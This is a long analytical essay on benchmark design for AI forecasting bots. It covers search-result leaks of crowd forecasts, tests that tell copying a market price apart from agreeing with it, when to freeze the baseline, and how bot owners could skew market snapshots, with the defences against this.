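| Judge raised a flag | 16 | 65 |
| Judge raised no flag | 9 | 412 |

Four out of five of the judge's flags were false alarms, and it missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. Only about 2% of unflagged results contained a leak, but mostly because leaks were uncommon. Alur and colleagues describe unflagged results as reliable, but a check that misses over a third of leaks is not enough to certify that a bot was blind to the crowd's forecast.

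Rare leaks also add up, because a bot makes many searches. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak. If ten agents each read five results, and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one agent sees a leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0165)^{50} \approx 56\%$$

In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower this figure. The leaks also had little effect on the study's scores, since removing every flagged response changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

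That reassurance does not apply to crowd forecasts. A live question has no outcome to leak, but its odds may circulate the whole time it is open, so leaked forecasts could be much more common. A judge model would easily recognise some of them, such as a sentence about what 99% of traders expect. Others are harder to classify, such as a report that investors "widely expect" a cut, which conveys roughly the same forecast without a number.

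Organisers can also audit bots after the tournament. Metaculus has the right to inspect bots' code. An inspection would reveal a program written to query Polymarket, but not what a general search returned or whether a model looked for markets unprompted. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger warn in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that more capable models may start doing the latter.

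A proper audit therefore needs logs of the text each bot retrieved. With 173 bots and 297 scored questions, the spring tournament could have produced about 51,000 forecasts, each with its own search results. That is too much for staff to read, but they could check a random sample of the prize winners' logs. They would still depend on owners to keep complete logs, and some search tools built into language models return a summary instead of the source pages.

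### Comparing forecasts with the price

Organisers who can't observe what a bot read can look for signs of copying in its forecasts. Bastani and colleagues did this in October 2025 after noticing that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released that February, scored better than newer models on ForecastBench's market questions. The prompt included the market's forecast, so copying broke no rule. They concluded that GPT-4.5 was simply copying, because its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

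Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied similar tests to the entries on ForecastBench as of August 2026. Of 531 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. Dominus also counted how often forecasts fell within half a point of the price. Among the 30 leading entries, the highest shares were 67% for red-lizard and 58% for blue-turtle, both anonymous.

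Independent forecasters can also produce high figures, so these are weaker evidence of copying than they look. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on most of those. Suppose the market prices 25 questions at 2%, 25 at 98%, 25 at 30% and 25 at 70%. A bot that has never seen a price gives the same forecasts as the market on the first 50 and differs from it by ten points, up or down at random, on the rest. The bot matches the price exactly on half of the questions, and its correlation with the market is 0.98.

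Red-lizard's 67% is harder to explain this way. If its questions were typical, then even if it had matched the price on every nearly settled question, it would still have needed to match on a third of the others. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a forecaster who hadn't seen a price to come within half a point of it that often on open questions. Still, we can't tell from the figure how red-lizard made its forecasts. Dominus points out that external entrants do not publish their prompts, and an entry could have used either the price supplied by ForecastBench or a newer one found online.

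Copying is also hard to distinguish from agreement when the forecaster has seen the market price. The superforecasters in ForecastBench's human comparison had access to market prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. That person may have thought hard about the question before submitting 36%, but anyone using correlation with market prices to detect copying would count the forecast as copied.

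A correlation measured for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994 in its reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's claim that AI had matched superforecasters. But the institute had based its claim on newer systems, including one from a company called Cassi. Good Judgment had a stronger argument when it complained that the institute had not tested whether those systems forecast independently.

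### Tests that can separate copying from agreement

A more informative method looks at the occasions when the bot disagrees with the market. Let $f$ be the bot's forecast, $m$ the market price and $y$ the outcome. The mixture $wf + (1-w)m$ has the lowest Brier score when

$$w = \frac{\sum (f-m)(y-m)}{\sum (f-m)^2}$$

The weight $w$ is positive if the bot's forecasts tend to differ from the price in the right direction. A bot that copies the price and adds random noise gets a weight of about zero, even if its forecasts are highly correlated with the market.

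Alur and colleagues calculated this weight, limited to between 0 and 1, from 1,610 forecasts on 322 resolved markets. Their system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111, but its weight was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Mixing the two lowered the score to 0.106, so the system must have had some information that the price lacked. That information could have come from leaked outcomes, because the questions had already resolved, but the team's leak checks suggest that leaks probably don't explain the whole effect. The test can't show how much of the forecast came from the market, since a bot might copy most of the price and add a useful correction.

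To measure that, an organiser could deliberately change the price. It would run the same bot several times on each question, showing it the true price in half of the runs and an altered one in the others. The bot's reliance on the price is then

$$\beta = \frac{\bar f_{\text{altered}} - \bar f_{\text{true}}}{m_{\text{altered}} - m_{\text{true}}}$$

where each $\bar f$ is an average over runs, because language models give slightly different answers each time. Suppose the true price is 40% and the altered one is 55%. A pure copier moves from 40% to 55%, so $\beta$ is 1. A bot that had reached 40% by its own reasoning stays there, and $\beta$ is 0, although with the true price in view the two bots looked identical. Averaging over many questions, with the direction of the change chosen at random, would give a usable estimate for each bot.

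No published forecasting benchmark appears to have run this test. It would be easiest with models that have no web access, because a bot that can search may find the real price and notice the discrepancy. Organisers would have to leave the altered runs out of the rankings and tell entrants in advance that some prices might be false. A sensible forecaster gives a market price some weight, so a $\beta$ above zero would not be a fault in itself. The test measures reliance only on the price that the organisers supply. To find out whether a supposedly blind bot uses odds from the news, they would have to alter the odds inside the articles, which they can do only if they control the feed.

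## Freezing the baseline: which forecast to record, and when

A crowd's forecast changes as news arrives, so an organiser who compares bots with a crowd has to choose which day's forecast to use. This choice affects the result even if no bot sees the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench can be used to measure the effect because its organisers store the crowd's forecast from two different days.

### The two prices in ForecastBench

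The Forecasting Research Institute holds a ForecastBench round every two weeks, with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. One market question in September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data, such as share prices, conflict records and Wikipedia tables. A typical one was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Entrants submit one forecast on each market question and up to eight on each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

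In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the organisers build the question set ten days before forecasts are due, because in some rounds they need time to survey people as well. AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. Because of the ten-day gap, the organisers record the crowd's forecast on each market question twice: when they build the set (the freeze value) and on the day forecasts are due (the due-date value). Entrants receive the freeze value with the question. The organisers use the due-date value only in scoring, to measure how hard each question was. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast, so their freeze value is the latest figure in the data, such as the current number of riots.

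Under the 2024 rules, an entrant that skipped a market question received the due-date price as its forecast. Karger and colleagues conceded that this might look too generous, but they did not want anyone to gain an advantage by scraping the markets' websites. Under this rule, a bot with nothing to add to the crowd's forecast did better, on average, by skipping a question than by copying the number in its prompt. Dominus reports that by August 2026 the organisers were assigning 50% to skipped questions instead.

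### What ten days of news are worth

Suppose an organiser freezes the crowd's forecast at 30%, and news then moves the true chance to 20% or 40%, with equal odds. The expected Brier score of the frozen forecast is 0.17 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it averages 0.21. A bot that reads the news and submits the new chance averages 0.20:

$$\tfrac12\,(0.2 \times 0.8) + \tfrac12\,(0.4 \times 0.6) = 0.20$$

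The bot gains 0.01 without having better judgment than the crowd, whose members would have made the same change if asked again. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, this advantage is about 2.4 points a question. That is almost as much as the bot in the first section gained by correctly forecasting 80% when the crowd forecast 70%, and far more than the 0.26 points that separated the bot team from the Pros in summer 2026.

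The gain of 0.01 is the square of the ten-point move, and the same relation holds generally. Let $m_0$ be the old forecast, $m_1$ the new one and $y$ the outcome. If the new forecast is well calibrated and the old one contains nothing that would improve it, then

$$E\big[(m_0-y)^2\big] - E\big[(m_1-y)^2\big] = E\big[(m_1-m_0)^2\big]$$

A snapshot of the crowd's forecast gets worse in proportion to the square of how far that forecast has moved since. A month's delay may not matter on a question where little is happening, but a single day could make the snapshot useless on a question about a collapsing ceasefire.

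Dominus measured the effect on 3,175 resolved ForecastBench market questions. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076. If the formula holds for these prices, they typically moved by about nine percentage points in ten days. The moves must have varied in size, since the many prices close to 0% or 100% mostly barely move.

A difference of 0.0076 is large in this field. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best tournament entries were improving by 0.015 a year on market questions. An organiser who compared bots with the freeze value instead of the due-date price would make them look about six months more advanced than they are. When Dominus asked the institute why it scores tournament entries against the due-date price, it gave a similar reason, that these bots have tools to catch up on the news and should be compared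 with a price that also reflects that news.

A bot with web access can also look up the live price on the day it forecasts. Bastani and colleagues point out that models copying the freeze value were therefore using an older value when a newer one was available.

### Five possible moments

An organiser could take the snapshot at any of five moments.

| Moment of the snapshot | Who has fresher information | Whom this favours |
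|---|---|---|
| When the question is written | The bot | The bot |
| When the bots submit | Neither | Neither |
| When the crowd's forecast is revealed | The crowd, by the time since the bots' deadline | People, usually slightly |
| At the model's training cutoff | Neither if the model cannot search, otherwise the model | A model that can search |
| When the question resolves | The crowd | The crowd, often heavily |

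The fairest time to freeze the baseline is when the bots submit, but this requires a baseline that is up to date at that moment. A liquid market provides one at any hour. A panel of experts provides one only if the experts finish when the bots do, as Metaculus arranges for its Pros. If bots submit at different hours, then strictly speaking each needs its own snapshot. Copying is also most useful at submission, because a bot that finds the live price has exactly the forecast the organiser will compare it with. An organiser who freezes the baseline then has more reason to hide it than one who freezes it ten days earlier.

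Taking the two sides' forecasts from different dates can distort the gap between their scores. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the two on 16 races, using forecasts from 2 November, the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska. In Kansas, Polymarket had given the eventual winner 38% on 26 October and 53% on 2 November. If Good Judgment had used the older price for Kansas and changed nothing else, Polymarket's average would have been 0.111, and the superforecasters' lead would have grown by two thirds, from 0.015 to 0.025.

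A snapshot of a crowd forecast may reflect information older than the snapshot's date. Suppose ten people put an event at 30%, news raises the true chance to 50%, and four of them come back to update. The median is still 30%, so a snapshot taken that evening would record the old forecast under the new date. In the Quarterly Cup comparison of early 2025, some of the forecasts that Metaculus combined could have been almost a week old, so the crowd's later deadline did not guarantee that its forecast reflected the later news. Market prices have less of this problem because a single well-funded trader can move the price.

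The time of resolution is the least fair moment to record the baseline. By then the outcome may be public or nearly so, and a price of 98% may reflect a news report instead of a forecast. Nobody designing a tournament today would score a bot's forecast from March against a market price from election night, but researchers who work with old questions can easily do so by accident because the final price is often the easiest to download.

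### Prices matched to a training cutoff

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models to estimate probabilities for resolved Manifold questions using only what they had learned in training. Douven rejected the closing price as a baseline because Manifold traders keep updating until a question resolves, whereas a model without search has no information about events after its training data ends. Douven instead compared each model with the last price before its training cutoff.

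The choice of date made a considerable difference. On 208 questions, the average of the 15 models had a Brier score of 0.266, which is 2.7 times worse than the market's closing price, at 0.098. The price from August 2025, the latest cutoff among the models, scored 0.132, which reduced the ratio to 2.0. Every model still scored worse than its matched price, by factors between 1.61 and 2.64.

| Model | Training cutoff | Questions already resolved by then | Model's Brier score | Matched price's Brier score | Ratio |
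|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 27 | 0.347 | 0.204 | 1.71 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 92 | 0.286 | 0.142 | 2.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 156 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 |

Douven concludes that the market leads because it pools what many traders know, and not just because it has more recent news. This is probably right, but the matching works less well than the ratios suggest. If a question resolved before a model's cutoff, the last price before the cutoff is the closing price. This applies to 156 of the 208 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so three quarters of its matched prices are the kind Douven wanted to avoid. Douven replies that the model may have seen the outcomes of these questions in training, which should help the model and make the market's win more impressive. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was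 on the right side of 50% on only 70% of them, so it evidently had not memorized most of the outcomes, while the market had the advantage of trading until the close.

The matching is cleaner for the models with a cutoff in September 2024, because only 27 questions had resolved by then. The market's lead is smaller for these models, with ratios from 1.61 to 1.91. For the oldest models, about 55 of the markets had no bets by the cutoff, often because they did not exist yet, so Douven used the opening price instead. On Manifold, a market's creator sets that price, which is 50% by default. An opening price set after a model's cutoff could reflect news that the model never had. Douven reran the comparison without any question that might be affected, and the ratios still ranged from 1.40 to 2.68, so the opening prices don't explain the market's lead.

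None of the 15 models did better than answering 50% to everything, which would score 0.25. They had no access to news, and many of the questions depended on events after their training ended. For a bot that searches the web, the organiser needs the price from the hour of the search, not from the training cutoff.

Douven also explains why an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues got such a different result. In that experiment, the median of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. The people, like the models, had forecast only once, whereas Manifold's traders could watch each other and bet again. A market price may therefore be a much harder baseline to beat than a survey, even if both are recorded on the same date. The small number of questions may also be part of the explanation, since a large difference can go undetected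 with only 31.

### Superforecasters asked once, in July 2024

ForecastBench's best-known baseline is a set of human forecasts that the institute froze more than two years ago. In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days to answer 20 questions each, drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, a group stage began in which the superforecasters could read each other's forecasts, discuss the questions and answer more of them. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average. The median forecast for each question became the baseline.

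The first comparison was direct because the models and the superforecasters answered the same 200 questions by the same due date. The superforecasters had an overall Brier score of 0.096, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. Models released since then have answered other questions, and GPT-4.5, which led the models in October 2025, had answered none of the questions the superforecasters did.

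Good Judgment objected to this comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, calling it extrapolated instead of head-to-head. After the institute announced parity in July, Good Judgment wrote that the superforecasters had stopped competing two years earlier, while the machines kept improving.

The race comparison is misleading in one respect, because a bot that forecasts today has no news advantage over the 2024 panel. The institute judges the panel only on questions from July 2024, which the panel answered with the information available at the time. A bot that forecasts today against last week's price does have an advantage, since it has an extra week of news about the same question. The evidence of how good superforecasters are, however, is out of date. If they now forecast better than in 2024, perhaps because they use AI themselves, the frozen record understates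 their skill.

The institute connects the two periods through its difficulty adjustment, which makes errors count for less on questions that were hard to forecast. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the error of the due-date price. In effect, it compares the superforecasters with the markets of 2024 and the bots with the markets of 2026, then compares the two margins. This is fair if markets are equally accurate in both years. If markets have improved since 2024, the adjustment works against the bots, because a bot has to forecast better than the superforecasters did to earn the same margin. Good Judgment's metaphor suggests only errors that favor the bots.

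Dataset questions have no market, and results from 2024 and 2026 are linked through models that took part in overlapping rounds. Each link adds some error. If the comparison of each model with its successor had a standard error of 0.005, four independent links would have a combined standard error of 0.01, half the 0.02 that separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute warns in its parity announcement that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than a win for the AI systems.

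There is also little data on the human forecasters. Dominus found that 57 of the panel's market questions had resolved by August 2026. On these, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price on the due date scored 0.1003. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so they could have been barely better than the market or much better. Only one more of their questions resolved during July, so waiting will do little to narrow the interval, but a new panel would narrow it.

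Good Judgment's other complaints are about how the institute ran the panel. It says the superforecasters worked largely alone, with many questions, little time and little updating, whereas its own projects typically put at least 16 people on each question. The claim that they worked largely alone is hard to reconcile with a group stage that took up roughly half of the nine days. But people who had just met and exchanged comments for a few days were not the trained, standing team that Good Judgment has in mind. The same superforecasters might have done better under other conditions. Good Judgment fears that a second round of the same design would merely "reset the clock".

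The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by 5 December. Alexander, who wrote about the field on 19 November after talking to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

Metaculus avoids the problem by paying for new Pro forecasts in the seasons it compares. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and quoted its finding that the Pros led "by a large margin". By the summer season that Wilson reports, that lead had almost vanished. Comparing bots with a fresh panel now gives roughly the same result as comparing them with the frozen one. This makes the institute's conclusion more believable but does not validate the extrapolation, because Metaculus uses different people, different questions and a team of ten bots.

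### Tuning a bot to a stored crowd

A stored crowd forecast can also mislead the people who build bots, if they use it as a substitute for outcomes they don't have yet. Waiting for questions to resolve takes months, while the crowd's forecast on an open question is available at once. christian and Wilson (2025) describe an experiment of this kind at Metaculus in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*. A program generated 25 prompts, tried each of them on 112 open questions, and then altered and combined the five best to make 25 more, until it had tested 100. It scored each forecast $p$ as if the community prediction $c$ were the true probability:

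$$100\,\big[c\,(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)\,(\log_2(1-p) + 1)\big]$$

The score is highest when $p = c$, so nobody can beat the crowd on this measure. It can also rank a stale forecast above a better one. In the earlier example, the crowd's forecast is 30% and news has raised the true chance to 40%. A bot that forecasts 40% gets 8.8 points, and a bot that repeats the stale 30% gets 11.9. If the program had used the true chance instead of the crowd's forecast, the first bot would have scored 2.9 and the second −0.4.

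christian and Wilson were aware that the measure penalises a bot for improving on the crowd. They accepted this because it gave fast feedback with less noise than real outcomes. By its own standard the tuning worked, at least for some models. On 230 further questions, the best tuned prompt raised the score of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, from 15.02 to 21.53, where a perfect copy of the crowd would have scored 38.8. It did not help DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which did slightly better with the original prompt.

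The tuned prompt's apparent advantage for GPT-4.1 disappeared in live forecasting. In a follow-up that Metaculus published on 16 May 2026, the tuned prompt averaged +2.76 points a question in the autumn 2025 tournament and the untuned one averaged +4.71, each on about 350 questions. The untuned prompt's lead could be luck. If the two prompts' scores typically differed by 20 points on a question, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1, and the observed 1.95 would not quite reach significance.

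Possible causes listed by Metaculus include stale community predictions, practice questions unlike those in the tournament, and tuning that tested single forecasts when its live bots average several. It has not tested any of these. The mathematics alone is reason for caution, because the penalty for disagreeing with the crowd is largest for bots that could improve on the crowd's forecast.

Karger and colleagues' 2024 rules reduced this problem for unresolved questions. Until a market question resolved, they also scored a bot against the crowd, but they used the crowd's forecast from the day before scoring, which could be weeks or months after the bot had answered. A bot that forecast 40% early would therefore get credit once the crowd moved to 40%.

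## Keeping bots out of the baseline they are scored against

A snapshot stops the baseline from changing after the organiser records it, but bots may have influenced it before then. A bot's forecast can enter the crowd's average, its owner can trade in the market whose price is used as the baseline, or people can read the forecast and adjust their own.

### A bot inside the average

Suppose the people in a crowd put an event at 60%, a bot puts it at 80%, and the event happens. The crowd's Brier score is 0.16 and the bot's is 0.04, so the bot leads by 0.12. If the bot makes up a fifth of the average, the baseline becomes

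$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 64\%$$

and the bot's lead shrinks to 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the bot's deficit shrinks too, from 0.28 to 0.23.

Over many questions, this hurts good bots far more than it helps bad ones. Let $b$ be the people's forecast, $p$ the bot's, $\lambda$ the bot's share of the average and $q$ the true chance. The bot's expected lead is

$$\big(b + \lambda(p-b) - q\big)^2 - (p-q)^2$$

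If the bot is right ($q = p$), its lead is $(1-\lambda)^2(p-b)^2$. When $\lambda$ is one fifth, the lead falls from 0.04 to 0.026, a loss of 36%. If the people are right ($q = b$), the bot's deficit is $(1-\lambda^2)(p-b)^2$, which is only 4% smaller than it would be with no bots in the baseline. Counting bots in the baseline therefore makes it harder to notice that they have overtaken people.

A fifth of the forecasts on a question would be a lot for one bot, but all the bots on a platform could together reach that share. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, which would be enough on a question that 260 people had answered. Using the median would limit their effect. If the people's forecasts were spread evenly between 50% and 70% and every bot answered 80%, the median would rise from 60% to 62.5%, and it would rise no further if the bots answered 99%. But a bot could still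 gain influence on the community prediction by renewing its forecast every hour, because recent forecasts count for more.

According to its FAQ as of October 2025, Metaculus excludes bots from all aggregates by default and shows "Include Bots" in the sidebar of questions where it counts them. For spring 2026, Metaculus promised to compare bots with the "human community prediction", which suggests that the rule still applied. Since organisers can override the default, anyone who uses a community prediction as a human baseline should check each question's sidebar.

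The exclusion matters more now that bots and people often forecast in the same tournaments. In its summer 2026 announcement, Metaculus encouraged bot owners to enter the Metaculus Cup (formerly the Quarterly Cup) to compare their bots with people. Bots can't win prizes there, but they can in Market Pulse, a tournament where they have to keep updating their forecasts while questions are open.

Leaving out bot accounts does not keep AI out of the baseline. Metaculus (2025) lets people use AI tools in its competitions as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. Someone who asks a language model for a probability, finds its reasoning convincing and submits the number seems to comply. Because the Cup pays prizes only to people, the owner of a good bot also has a reason to submit its forecasts from a personal account. Metaculus's rules forbid this, but it would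 be hard to detect from the forecasts alone.

An organiser that has stored every forecast can remove the registered bots afterwards. In the example, subtracting the bot's share gives (64% − 0.2 × 80%) / 0.8 = 60%. Calculations like this cannot recover what people would have forecast without AI.

### People who read the bot's forecast

If everyone in the crowd reads the bot's forecast and moves a fifth of the way towards it, the baseline again becomes 64%, even though the organiser has excluded the bot from it. This is another reason to keep rationales private and give people and bots separate projects.

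In 2024, Metaculus published the bots' rationales after the bots' copy of a question closed, while people could still forecast in the Quarterly Cup until the reveal. If the rationales appeared promptly, people had a little time to read them before Metaculus recorded the human baseline. The Pros had almost no such opportunity in spring 2026, because they and the bots finished at the same time.

### Pushing the price before the snapshot

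Prediction markets do not publish a separate price that excludes trades by bots. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites an experiment in which six language models traded with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket for 57 days. Six accounts probably had little effect on prices, but a market price reflects the views of everyone who trades, and some of those traders are now AI.

A bot that trades honestly reduces its own lead, because its trades move the price towards its forecast. A dishonest owner can do the opposite. Suppose a thin market, meaning one with few open orders, correctly prices an event at 60%. Just before the snapshot, the owner sells until the price falls to 40%, then submits 60% as the bot's forecast. The expected Brier scores are

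$$\text{baseline: } 0.6 \times 0.6^2 + 0.4 \times 0.4^2 = 0.28 \qquad \text{bot: } 0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

The bot gains 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point push. Pushing the price up to 80% would have produced the same gain. The owner did not need to know anything about the event, because the bot's forecast was simply the price before the push.

The owner pays for this by selling contracts for less than they are worth. If other traders have offered to buy 500 contracts at prices spread evenly between 60 and 40 cents, the owner receives an average of 50 cents for contracts worth 60, an expected loss of $50. On Manifold, the owner would lose only play money.

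One push proves little, because the bot gains 0.20 if the event happens and loses 0.20 if it does not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the lead on a question has variance $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$, where $b$ is now the recorded price. Here the standard deviation is 0.196, so the owner would need about 100 pushes for the average lead to reach two standard errors. On all other questions the bot could copy the price, which adds no noise. At $50 a push, a statistically significant win over the market would cost about $5,000, which a company that wanted to advertise its bot could afford.

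These calculations describe what the rules would allow and do not come from a documented case of manipulation.

### Ways to protect the snapshot

An organiser could record market prices just before publishing the list of questions, so that bot owners would have to guess which markets to manipulate. ForecastBench's question bank held 2,060 market questions in 2024. If a round drew 250 of them at random, only about one in eight manipulated markets would be in the round. If bots had to answer within a day, the recorded price would also be nearly current, unlike ForecastBench's freeze value.

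If the price has to come from the period when bots are forecasting, the organiser could store prices all day and pick the moment at random after the day is over, so there is no secret time to leak. Or it could use the average or median price over the whole period. The table shows what a 20-point push would gain if the price otherwise stayed at 60% for 24 hours.

| Price used as the baseline | Push lasts 1 hour | Push lasts 6 hours |
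|---|---|---|
| Price at a known moment | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Price at a random moment | 0.0017 | 0.01 |
| 24-hour average | 0.00007 | 0.0025 |
| 24-hour median | 0 | 0 |

Averaging works better than sampling at a random moment because the gain depends on the square of the error. With random sampling, a one-hour push has a 1-in-24 chance of earning the full 0.04, but it shifts the daily average by less than one point, and the square of that is tiny. The median doesn't change unless the push lasts at least half the day, which would give other traders that long to buy the underpriced contracts.

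However, both the average and the median respond slowly to real news. If an announcement at noon moves the price from 30% to 50%, the daily average is 40%, and a bot that submits 50% in the evening gains 0.01 just for being up to date. An average over three or four hours close to the deadline would be a reasonable compromise on most questions.

A minimum trading volume makes it more expensive to push a market's price, but volume is an imperfect measure of how hard the price is to move. A market that was busy yesterday may have few open orders tonight, and a bot's owner can raise the volume by trading between two accounts. An organiser should also exclude markets with a wide gap between the best offers to buy and sell, because some benchmarks use the mid-price, which is halfway between them. If those offers are 40 and 80 cents, the mid-price is 60 cents. Anyone can lower it to 40.5 cents by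 offering to sell one contract at 41 cents, and won't have to trade if nobody accepts the offer before the price is recorded.

Organisers can also check afterwards for pushes by rescoring the bots against prices from a few hours before and after the snapshot. A lead that appears only against the snapshot prices deserves investigation.

### ForecastBench's due-date price

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment relies on the due-date price, so a submitter who moved that price could affect the scores. Karger and colleagues' timetable gives AI teams 24 hours, from midnight to 23:59 UTC on the due date. The window was kept short partly to leave teams less time to game the system. This makes it harder to research hundreds of questions by hand, but a day is plenty of time to trade in a few thin markets.

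This could work only if ForecastBench records the price after teams see the questions. Karger and colleagues describe a nightly update at midnight UTC, but the timetable alone doesn't show whether the due-date price comes from the update at the start or the end of that day. Teams would see the questions too late to affect the price at the start of the day, but would have almost 24 hours to affect the price at the end.

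Even in the second case, a push would not help a bot overtake rivals in the same round, because they would all get the same difficulty adjustment. It would help only against entries from other rounds, including the 2024 superforecasters, and only modestly. Dominus reconstructs the superforecasters' Brier Index of 75.6 on market questions from an adjusted score of 0.0596. A bot at that level would need its adjusted score to fall by 0.0048 to gain one point on that index. That would take 20-point pushes on about 30 of the 250 markets in every round it entered, and would raise its overall index by only half a point, because dataset questions make up half of the overall index.

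Thirty sudden price moves on one day would be easy to notice on Polymarket, and they would cost real money. Manifold is more vulnerable, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, still lists it among the sources in 2026. Karger and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing markets with plenty of active trading. Teams also have to apply by email for an upload folder, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, so the organisers know whom to ask about a suspicious entry, though they would still have to connect that team to a trading account.

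The 2024 rule scored unresolved questions against the crowd's latest forecast, so an owner could also have improved a bot's provisional score by pushing the market towards the bot's forecast. The gain would have lasted only until the price recovered or the question resolved.

### Foresight Arena

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed the Foresight Arena benchmark so that nobody has to trust the organiser to report results honestly. It records forecasts on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can secretly change. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, chosen for high trading volume over the previous 24 hours and recent price movement.

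A bot submits its forecasts in two steps. Before the deadline, it runs the round number, its forecasts and a secret random number together through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and posts only the fingerprint. After the deadline, it publishes the forecasts and the secret number, and a program on the blockchain recomputes the fingerprint to check that nothing has changed. If the input didn't include the secret number, a rival could work out the forecasts early by testing likely ones until the fingerprints matched.

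This stops traders from following a bot's forecast before the deadline, but rivals may still be able to copy it. The published formula for the fingerprint doesn't include the bot's address, so a rival could post the same fingerprint under its own name, wait for the first bot to publish its forecasts, and then publish them too. The program could prevent this by rejecting duplicates or by including the address in the fingerprint.

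The baseline is Polymarket's mid-price at the deadline. A bot's Alpha Score is the baseline's Brier score minus the bot's own, so copying the price scores zero, and forecasting 80% when the price is 60% scores +0.12 if the event happens. Bots can see the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's bot can also look up the price's recent history, and it forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline, so it has almost the same news as the market.

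The blockchain does not stop an owner from manipulating the market price. Because the deadline is public, an owner could post a fingerprint for 60% and then push the market to 40% in the remaining minutes. A 20-point push on one question in each seven-question round would raise the average Alpha Score by 0.0057. That is more than the 0.0049 scored by the best bot in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's results, which so far come from a simulation, not live forecasts. Such a push would usually be very expensive on Polymarket's busiest questions, so the volume requirement protects the baseline from this manipulation more than the blockchain does.

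Users also have to trust whoever supplies the price. The program reads outcomes directly from the blockchain, but Polymarket matches its orders off the blockchain, so the benchmark's curator has to supply the mid-prices. The curator is a program with public rules, but it can't verify a price it receives from outside. Anyone who doubts a recorded price can compare it with Polymarket's price history.

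## Scoring a bot against the frozen price

A bot that only submits the market's forecast can get very different scores depending on the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used a test set of 200 market questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025, on which copying the market scored a Brier Index of 81.5. Copying the freeze value scored 71.0 on the 3,175 resolved questions that Dominus collected, which were much harder to forecast.

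A raw score is therefore weak evidence of a bot's skill unless its rivals answered the same questions. Bots on ForecastBench often answer different questions because they enter and leave in different rounds, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares each bot's error with the market's error on the same question.

### From squared error to Brier Index

Let $f_i$ be the bot's forecast on market question $i$, $m_i$ the due-date price and $y_i$ the outcome. The bot's gap to the price is its Brier score minus the price's:

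$$g_i = (f_i - y_i)^2 - (m_i - y_i)^2$$

A negative gap means the bot was closer to the outcome than the market. If the price is 70% and the bot forecasts 80%, the gap is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the question resolves Yes and 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15 if it resolves No.

The institute averages the gaps over all the bot's resolved market questions and adds a constant $C$, which is the price's average Brier score over every resolved market question in the benchmark. In August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769. The sum is the adjusted Brier score, and the usual formula converts it to an index:

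$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{\bar g + C}\right)$$

Adding the constant $C$ puts the average gap back on the familiar scale. A bot that answers 50% to every question in the pool has an average gap of $0.25 - C$, so adding $C$ gives 0.25 and the expected index of 50.

Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, took these steps from ForecastBench's public code. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* restates the same formula from the institute's methodology paper, including the 0.25 for a bot that always answers 50%. In that version, if a bot beats the price by more than $C$ on average, its negative adjusted score is set to zero, which caps the index at 100. No leading entry is close to that cap.

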